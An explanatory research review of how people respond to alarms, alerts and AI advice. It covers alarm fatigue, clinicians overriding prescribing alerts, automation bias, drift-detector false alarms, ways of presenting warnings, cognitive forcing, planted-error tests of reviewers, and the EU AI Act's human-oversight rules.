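Reviewers who know the subject well may be able to spot a wrong answer without a score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists assessed breast images with the help of AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. Advanced trainees' odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of beginners' odds. When the estimates were wrong, median confidence was 1 out of 5 among advanced trainees and 3 among beginners.

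## When do people stop responding to alarms and dashboards, and when are they right to?

People respond less to an alarm that is often false, and they are often right to. Failures are usually rare, so even a good alarm can be false most times it sounds, and checking it is worthwhile only if a missed failure would do enough harm. But doctors also override many prescribing alerts they should have followed, so people are sometimes wrong to ignore alarms. Few studies have tested how people respond to dashboards, or to notices that an AI system has become less accurate.

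### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs an AI system for 1,000 hours and it fails in 10 of them. A sensitive alarm catches 90% of failures and also sounds in 5% of normal hours. It will sound in nine of the hours with failures and in about 50 of the 990 normal hours, so only about 15% of its alarms are true. There are 99 times as many normal hours as failures, so a small error rate in normal hours produces most of the alarms.

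With a stricter setting, the alarm might catch 70% of failures and sound in 0.5% of normal hours. It would then give seven true alarms and about five false ones, so nearly 60% of alarms would be true, but the company would miss three failures instead of one.

The share of true alarms also depends on how often the system fails. If it failed in 100 of the 1,000 hours, two-thirds of the sensitive alarm's warnings would be true, although the alarm hadn't changed.

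Some tools for monitoring AI do much worse than this. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested tools that look for drift, which is a change in the data reaching a model that can make it less accurate. Each tool compared daily batches of data with a reference set over 30 days in which nothing had changed. At its standard setting, a widely used measure called the population stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two days with 200. Small batches differ from the reference set by chance, and the measure is very sensitive to those differences.

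A tool that raises fewer alarms isn't necessarily better. Another tool that Singh tested almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly every change he introduced. Even a correct alarm about a change in the data doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a model may keep working well after such a change. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists connecting detected changes to a model's actual results as a problem that still needs work.

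### When is it right to ignore an alarm?

If a check always finds a failure in time to prevent the harm, an overseer should check an alarm when

chance that the alarm is true × cost of a missed failure > cost of a check.

Suppose the burden of a check is 1 and the harm from a missed failure is 5. Checking one of the sensitive alarm's warnings then prevents 0.15 × 5, or about 0.8, of harm on average. That is less than the burden of the check, so ignoring the alarm is reasonable. If the harm from a missed failure is 20, checking prevents about 3 on average and is worthwhile.

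The table gives the total cost of checks and missed failures over the 1,000 hours.

| Policy | Missed failure costs 5 | Missed failure costs 20 | Missed failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Check every sensitive alarm | 64 | 79 | 159 |
| Check every strict alarm | 27 | 72 | 312 |

The strict alarm is the better choice until a missed failure costs about 23 times as much as a check. Above that ratio, the company should accept the extra false alarms from a less strict alarm.

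An overseer who ignores the sensitive alarm is therefore being sensible when a missed failure costs 5, but is probably under-weighting the alarm when one costs 20. Even then, ignoring it may suit the overseer if the employer pays for the failures.

A sensible habit can become a mistake when circumstances change. Suppose a missed failure means a loss of 5, and the overseer has rightly been ignoring the sensitive alarm. The overseer then receives a notice that the system now fails in 50 hours out of every 1,000. About half of the alarms will now be true, and checking one will save about 2.4. An overseer who keeps ignoring the alarm is now under-weighting the notice.

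### Do people respond in line with an alarm's accuracy?

In laboratory experiments, people usually respond more often to more accurate alarms, but not always in the most efficient way. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

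Matching is a poor policy if a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, ignoring every alarm is right 70% of the time, while responding to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Outside the laboratory, occasional checks can also show that an alarm's accuracy has changed.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 students, who watched for faulty products in a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faults and also went off for 40% of fault-free products. The researchers varied how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. Students practised with feedback and then saw exact figures for the alarm's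 accuracy. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all when 70% or more were true. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to ignore alarms that were usually false, and students who did otherwise responded too often.

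In the second experiment, students could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. They checked most alarms even when 90% were false, and almost nobody ignored them. Their decisions about alarms were 98% correct when 90% of alarms were false, but 82% correct when 30% were false, because students with the more accurate alarm often acted on it without checking.

Participants were probably checking too much when alarms were rarely true. Students in the first experiment earned 1.5 points for about ten seconds of other work, so they could have earned roughly 1.2 points in the eight seconds a check took. When 10% of alarms were true, checking gained them an average of only 0.4 points over ignoring the alarm, because one time in ten it turned a two-point loss into a two-point gain. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may dislike missing a fault more than raising a false alarm, even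 when the penalties are equal.

Making the check take almost twice as long changed little, but giving students a third task had more effect. With three tasks, they ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and usually acted on them without checking when 70% were true. They also checked fewer products for which no alarm had sounded. When the chance that such a product was free of faults fell from 98% to 93%, students with two tasks went from checking almost none to checking about 40%, but those with three tasks checked only about 9%.

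A heavy workload made people less responsive, as crowded days seem to do for investors. But given the points available, the busy students who ignored a nearly always false alarm used their time better than the less busy students who checked it.

Real overseers rarely know exactly how accurate an alarm is, and they may not always respond to differences in accuracy. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people looking for road hazards ignored the warnings once these included false alarms, whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable.

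People also have trouble discounting an aid that is less accurate than they are. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort products with help from an aid whose advice was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They designed the task so that students' unaided accuracy would fall between the two. Students relied too little on the better aid and too much on the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not reduce their use of the worse one. If overseers behave like this, some will keep following an AI system after it has become less accurate than they are.

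### Which prescribing alerts do doctors wrongly override?

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies or dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors examined the overrides and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

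An override rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show by itself how good people's judgement is. Combining the two figures gives a better idea. The table does this for three sets of alerts: dose alerts in intensive care, from a study by Wong and colleagues in the review; drug interaction alerts in primary care, from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*; and alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming the doctors were right whenever they accepted an alert.

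| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, out of all alerts | Heeded, out of alerts that deserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, intensive care | 93% | 89% | 10% | 40% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% | 19% | 68% |
| Kidney risk, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55% | 28% |

Doctors overrode alerts most often in intensive care, but they wrongly overrode only about one in ten alerts there. They overrode a smaller share of kidney-risk alerts, but wrongly overrode more than half of all those alerts. An employer who looked only at override rates would therefore worry most about intensive care, where wrong overrides were less common.

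Most of the overrides in the first two rows were reasonable, but in all three rows doctors overrode many alerts that deserved a response. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because some of the alerts that doctors accepted would have been unnecessary. The figures are also rough, partly because the reviewers in the drug-interaction study sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

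Reviewers can also disagree about which overrides are appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, partly because the alerts and hospitals differed. All five studies that examined harm from inappropriate overrides reported an increase.

### Fatigue or judgement?

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's responses to alarms after they have faced too many. It is a common complaint in intensive care, where a nurse may face 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, as many as 85% to 99% of these alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Estimates vary widely, though. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that found 71% of alarms valid and another that found only 17% properly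 triggered.

Nurses sometimes silence an alarm instead of judging each warning. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse described a colleague whose back was turned when a patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. The alarm had been silenced, so nobody noticed in time, and the patient needed resuscitation. Someone who discounts an alarm can still respond if the next warning looks serious, but not if the alarm has been silenced.

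Hospital records make it hard to tell whether prescribers override alerts out of fatigue or judgement. In the kidney study, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. The frequent alerts may have worn them down. But a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps a patient on the drug may get the same alert at the next prescription, so frequent overriding could also cause frequent alerts.

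*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors miss the true ones. The number of alerts may also contribute. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Doctors there overrode 95% of all alerts.

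However, response rates don't always fall over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a more targeted alert, for patients whose genes make them clear certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with little change in between.

The doctors also took account of what they knew about the patient. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and 96% when the patient had not. Past experience with a drug is relevant evidence, though it doesn't guarantee safety. But the doctors may have paid too little attention to how strong the warning was, because they accepted the alert only slightly more often for patients with the more serious form of the genetic problem (70%, compared with 61%).

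### Automation bias

People can also trust automation too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over better evidence, or to overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. Complacency, a closely related term, means failing to monitor a system that seems reliable. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat the two as one and review 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total.

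Some effects are large. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Sato and colleagues studied monitoring with warning signals that were 70% reliable. People in a high-risk version of the task trusted the signals more, especially when they were busy, although the signals were no more reliable. Despite trusting the signals more, they still divided their attention effectively.

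Three of the studies found no evidence of automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people making employment decisions followed an AI's advice mainly when it matched their stereotypes. Romeo and Conti selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so their review can't show how common the problem is among overseers in general.

People could learn both automation bias and the habit of ignoring alarms from experience. Overseers learn to ignore alarms that have usually been false and to follow an AI that has usually been right. Either habit can be sensible until the system's reliability changes.

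Long experience with automation may also make it harder to respond properly to a warning. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less its operators practice the skills they need when it fails. An overseer might then believe a warning that an AI's performance has declined and still be unable to find the errors. The paper does not test this with new data.

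### How quickly do people respond when an AI gets worse?

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 positions.

| Positions | Good moves chosen after seeing the advice |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20, before the decline | 70% |
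| 21 to 25 | 21% |
| 26 to 30 | 33% |

Just after the decline, people did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion. The moves they chose before seeing the advice had not become significantly worse, so the drop came from how they used the AI. They then recovered slightly, which suggests they were adjusting, but only about 8% regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. Ten positions may have been too few to show how far they would eventually adjust.

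A dashboard could make such a decline easier to see, but there is little evidence on whether people would use it. In the closest test, *Engaging with AI* (2025), some participants saw a chart of the AI's past performance. The chart did not improve how well their reliance matched the AI's accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence in its answers did. The researchers suggest that the chart added complexity without helping people understand the model.

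Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Kupfer and colleagues gave people dashboards to help them choose between job applicants. People checked the AI's recommendations more carefully after learning that it could make errors, but emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect. They checked less when the dashboard condensed the data heavily, although their decisions were no worse. The dashboards showed information about the applicants and did not show whether the AI was becoming less reliable.

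Researchers have published few direct studies of people watching AI monitoring dashboards or receiving notices that an AI's performance has declined. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. One exception is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, which followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. But it examined how their work changed, and eight people are too few to estimate reliably how overseers respond to warnings.

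Engineers' accounts suggest that they treat alerts about AI models much as doctors treat prescribing alerts. False alerts were the most common complaint about monitoring in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study. Some engineers had silenced alerts, which could hide real declines in model performance, and one estimated that 90% of alerts did not need immediate action. Another described a project that tells engineers how often their colleagues have ignored an alert. This could help them set priorities, but it could also spread a bad habit, because an alert that people often ignore isn't necessarily false.

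Many organisations may have no alarm to ignore. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites Zimelewicz and colleagues' survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use were not monitored at all. The title of *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggests that hospital staff may also not know whose job it is to act when a model's performance declines.

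An alarm can itself be an AI system that becomes less accurate. *From model failure to system harm* describes a prediction model used across the US Veterans Health Administration that produced more false positives over time. It also cites evidence that doctors became less responsive to repeated AI prompts during colonoscopies. People may be right to respond less to an alarm that is becoming less accurate, so a study needs to track both the alarm's accuracy and people's responses to it. An organisation can also switch off such an alarm for everyone. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used AI system for sepsis alerts had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it no longer suited the patients.

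The older evidence is a reasonable guide to how overseers will treat frequent alarms that interrupt their work, but a weaker guide to how they will treat a status panel they must remember to open or a single notice that a model has become less accurate. Fatigue is less likely with a rare notice, but overseers also get no practice in judging what it means. The notices of late accounts are a closer comparison, and only about a fifth of the price response to them was immediate.

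An organisation could copy the hospital studies to find out how its own overseers respond to alarms. Experts would review a random sample of the alarms that overseers ignored and a sample of those they acted on. The experts would need to judge each alarm by what the overseer could have known at the time, because an alarm that turned out to be false may still have been worth checking.

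## Which ways of presenting a warning lead people to act on it?

Warnings seem to work best when they make it easy to check for errors. In one large experiment, links to sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas explanations led them to accept more of both. Describing where an AI tends to fail has helped mainly when people could see the right answer for themselves. Making people think before they see an AI's answer reduced over-reliance in an early experiment, but later results are mixed. An organisation can also rely less on the overseer's judgement, for instance by pausing a system automatically after a warning, but there is less direct evidence that such measures work.

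### Saying where the AI fails

A general disclaimer leaves the overseer to work out which outputs to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested more specific warnings, which give the AI's accuracy on a particular type of case. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, what satellite images showed, or which bird species a photo showed. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 had help from a simulated AI, and about 25 had both the AI and these warnings.

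The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. These less accurate groups included two similar kinds of woodpecker and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People in the description group saw a note about the AI's record beside each of those ten items.

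The descriptions worked best on the woodpeckers. People who had the AI without descriptions did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they copied its mistakes. Adding the descriptions improved results significantly over the AI alone. People could tell the birds apart by sight, so the descriptions mainly had to prompt them to look.

The descriptions made no significant difference to how participants did on the hotel reviews they covered, even though they were strong warnings. When a question has only two possible answers and an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten flagged reviews and copied it on the rest could expect to get 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. Copying every answer would give 73%, and participants averaged less than that even with the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues suggest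 that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. A warning worded "the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better.

The descriptions did not make people distrust the AI in general. On the 20 ordinary items, people who saw them followed the AI slightly more, if anything. But descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI alone on any of the three tasks. The significant gains were over people who had no AI, at about 14 percentage points on reviews and eight on birds. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* credits the descriptions with improvements in all three tasks, which is more than these results support. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

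### Making an answer easier to check

An overseer who doubts an answer may still accept it because checking takes too long. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two features that might help: an explanation and links to three web pages. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictitious AI, half of them wrong. Each answer came with one feature, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

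The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the links' protection against wrong answers.

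The benefit of links was limited because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link still answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were generally accurate. People who had links but ignored them answered correctly 24% of the time. Links also raised people's average confidence when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links.

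Kim and colleagues also examined explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the AI stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions acted as a warning sign, but people still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were contradictory, and because the contradictions arose naturally, those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

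Explanations can reduce over-reliance if checking them is much easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which an AI suggested the exit from a maze. Turn-by-turn directions did not stop people from accepting wrong exits, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. A picture of the AI's route crossing a wall did stop them, especially in the hardest mazes. People also over-relied less when they could earn a bonus for correct answers, which suggests that some had been able to check but hadn't thought it worth the effort.

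A coding agent could apply the same idea by listing the files a command would delete instead of explaining why the command is safe. The user can compare the list with what they meant to delete, whereas an explanation is another claim they would have to check.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people's automatic acceptance of an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of these with 199 participants, who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

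The AI suggested the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. On these, people followed it 64% of the time when they saw its suggestion at once, and 48% of the time when the display made them think first. Making people think first also raised their rate of correct choices from 8% to 27%. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so it closed a little under half of the gap between people with and without AI.

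Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. This implies that forcing lowered their accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. It therefore reduced reliance on good advice too, but by less than it reduced reliance on bad advice. By the same rough calculation, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An organisation could leave forcing off while a system performs well and switch it on after a warning that the system has become less accurate.

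Later studies give less reason for confidence in cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, on tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the measures that worked, but cites only one study for it.

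*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI outputs. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

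People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered questions about changes to the plan, but neither group did significantly better than people who had no questions. The assumptions group had the highest average accuracy, yet in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no questions. The paper's summary calls the assumption questions the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but these conflicting results don't show that they work better than no questions. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, even though the group that answered them accepted more faulty drafts than the assumptions group.

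People may also stop using a system that demands more thought. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the forcing designs and that those already inclined to think hard benefited most. It quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such demands better than consumers.

### Fewer decisions and safer defaults

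All of these measures still depend on an attentive person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every step of an AI agent's work. It recommends requiring human decisions based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

A good record justifies less relaxation than it may seem to. If an agent has taken *n* similar actions without a serious failure, and failures are independent of each other, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as

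3 / *n*,

the upper end of the usual 95% range. After 1,000 clean actions, the rate could be 0.3%. If a failure costs 1,000 times as much as a check that would prevent it, checking is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, so the agent would need about 3,000 clean actions before the check could safely go. For an action that could destroy the only copy of a company's records, the required number might run into the millions. Human review therefore makes most sense for actions that are rare, costly and hard to undo.

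Removing routine prompts saves people's attention, but in Yan's experiment it did not make them refuse more of the bad requests.

A default can help when people do nothing. In the earlier example, an AI checker's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Suppose the notice of this decline automatically starts an inspection of everything the checker passes. An overseer who never reads the notice will still catch the faults. But one who reads it and gives it half weight will estimate the risk at 7.7%, below the 10% at which they think inspection is worthwhile, and may switch the inspections off. The default protects against under-weighting only if switching it off requires evidence, such as a fresh sample of outputs showing that the checker has recovered.

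Pausing a system also has drawbacks. If an alarm is usually false, an automatic pause would mostly stop a system that was working. An automatic pause suits alarms that are usually right, and failures so harmful that preventing them justifies many unnecessary stops.

Mitchell and colleagues collect many other proposals for overseeing AI agents. Their position paper contains no experiments, but other studies have tested some of these proposals or similar ones.

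| Proposal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Record one's own view before seeing the AI's | Reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in Buçinca's experiment |
| Choose whether to see the AI's answer | Reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in the same experiment |
| Answer a probing question before approving | No clear gain over having no questions in Ghosh's experiment |
| Require approval for consequential actions | Most testers approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's test |
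| Check actions automatically as well | The check blocked most of those commands |
| Reward careful review | Bonuses reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments |

Other proposals include letting people review related actions as a batch, enforcing breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and having staff regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that nobody should approve an output if they benefit from its approval. These ideas are plausible because they are based on research into automation and fatigue, but the paper doesn't show how much any of them would improve oversight of AI agents.

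### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation normally can't count the errors its reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses too many could take a break, move to another task or retrain. Anthropic tested approval prompts in much the same way.

Planting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%. Most organisations would have to combine results from a whole team to detect anything but a large change in that rate.

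The test also needs sound outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. An organisation should therefore record how often reviewers reject sound outputs. It could then test a warning by sending it to a random half of its reviewers. If the warning improves their judgement, they should catch more planted errors than the other half without rejecting many more sound outputs.

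Planting errors makes errors more common, which may itself keep reviewers alert. If so, the results would apply while the planting continues, and performance could fall once it stops. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if they are cruder than real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs of declining attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff performance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software times each review can leave the page open for longer.

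### Do more reviewers help?

Adding reviewers helps less if they can see one another's judgements. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, modelled people who decide one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression of the story, sees the same AI verdict as everyone else, and sees what earlier people decided. If the AI is right with probability *a* and a private impression is right with probability *q*, the AI's verdict is worth

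ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)] / ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

private impressions.

Suppose five reviewers use such a system to judge whether an output is sound, and sound and faulty outputs are equally common. The AI is right 80% of the time and each reviewer's own impression is right 70% of the time, so the AI's verdict should count for about 1.6 times as much as one impression. A sensible first reviewer will side with the AI even when their own impression disagrees. Later reviewers learn nothing from that decision and do the same. If all five approve the output, the chance that it is sound is still 80%. A manager who treated the AI's verdict and the five approvals as independent judgements would put the chance at 99.6%.

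If the same five people judged the output without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's decisions, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Individually, they are less accurate than the AI, but their errors partly cancel out.

Reviewers are more likely to correct a wrong verdict when it comes from a weaker AI. If the AI is right 60% of the time, its verdict is worth about half as much as one reviewer's own impression, so the first reviewer follows their own judgement. If that matches the AI's verdict, everyone afterwards should agree with them. A long enough line of reviewers will overturn a wrong verdict from this AI about 62% of the time, but will never overturn one from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Lu and colleagues call this a trade-off between preserving correct verdicts and correcting wrong ones.

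Real people follow the AI less readily than the perfectly rational people in the model. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment on news stories and found that the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much as the judgements of three to six other people. A minority would follow the AI against their own impression. In simulations, showing different people verdicts from different AI systems kept the group's judgement informative more reliably than bringing in experts when agreement formed slowly. Even if people don't behave exactly as the model predicts, several approvals in a row may contain much less evidence than they seem to.

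Organisations can keep reviewers more independent by having them record their decisions before seeing anyone else's. But this isn't enough if they all see the same persuasive AI answer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of faults. If they miss faults independently, they will both miss only 16% of them. If the AI's answer misleads them on the same cases, they could both miss the same 40%, and the second reviewer would catch no additional faults.

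### What does EU law ask of overseers?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a company must supply such a system in a way that lets overseers understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, detect and address unexpected performance, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that the Act expects overseers to be able to interpret the system's outputs, override or disregard them, and intervene.

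These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that when certain systems identify a person, the Act also requires two qualified people to verify the result separately before anyone acts on it. Having a second person countersign the first one's decision does not satisfy the rule. Both reviewers could still make the same mistake because they start from the same AI match, but separate checks at least prevent one from copying the other. EU or national law can waive the rule for some uses in policing, migration and border control, where a wrong identification can be especially harmful.

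Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than separate checking. The warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments gave people only partial protection. Those warnings were about the AI's faults, but Article 14 also asks overseers to be aware of their own automation bias, which the experiments did not test. In Spearing and colleagues' research, readers became more sceptical of AI but did not clearly become harder to mislead.

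*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. In the experiments on links and mazes, changing what was on the screen changed how often people accepted wrong answers, which supports the concern about design. If a supplier only tells overseers about automation bias, their display, their workload and the difficulty of checking an answer stay the same.
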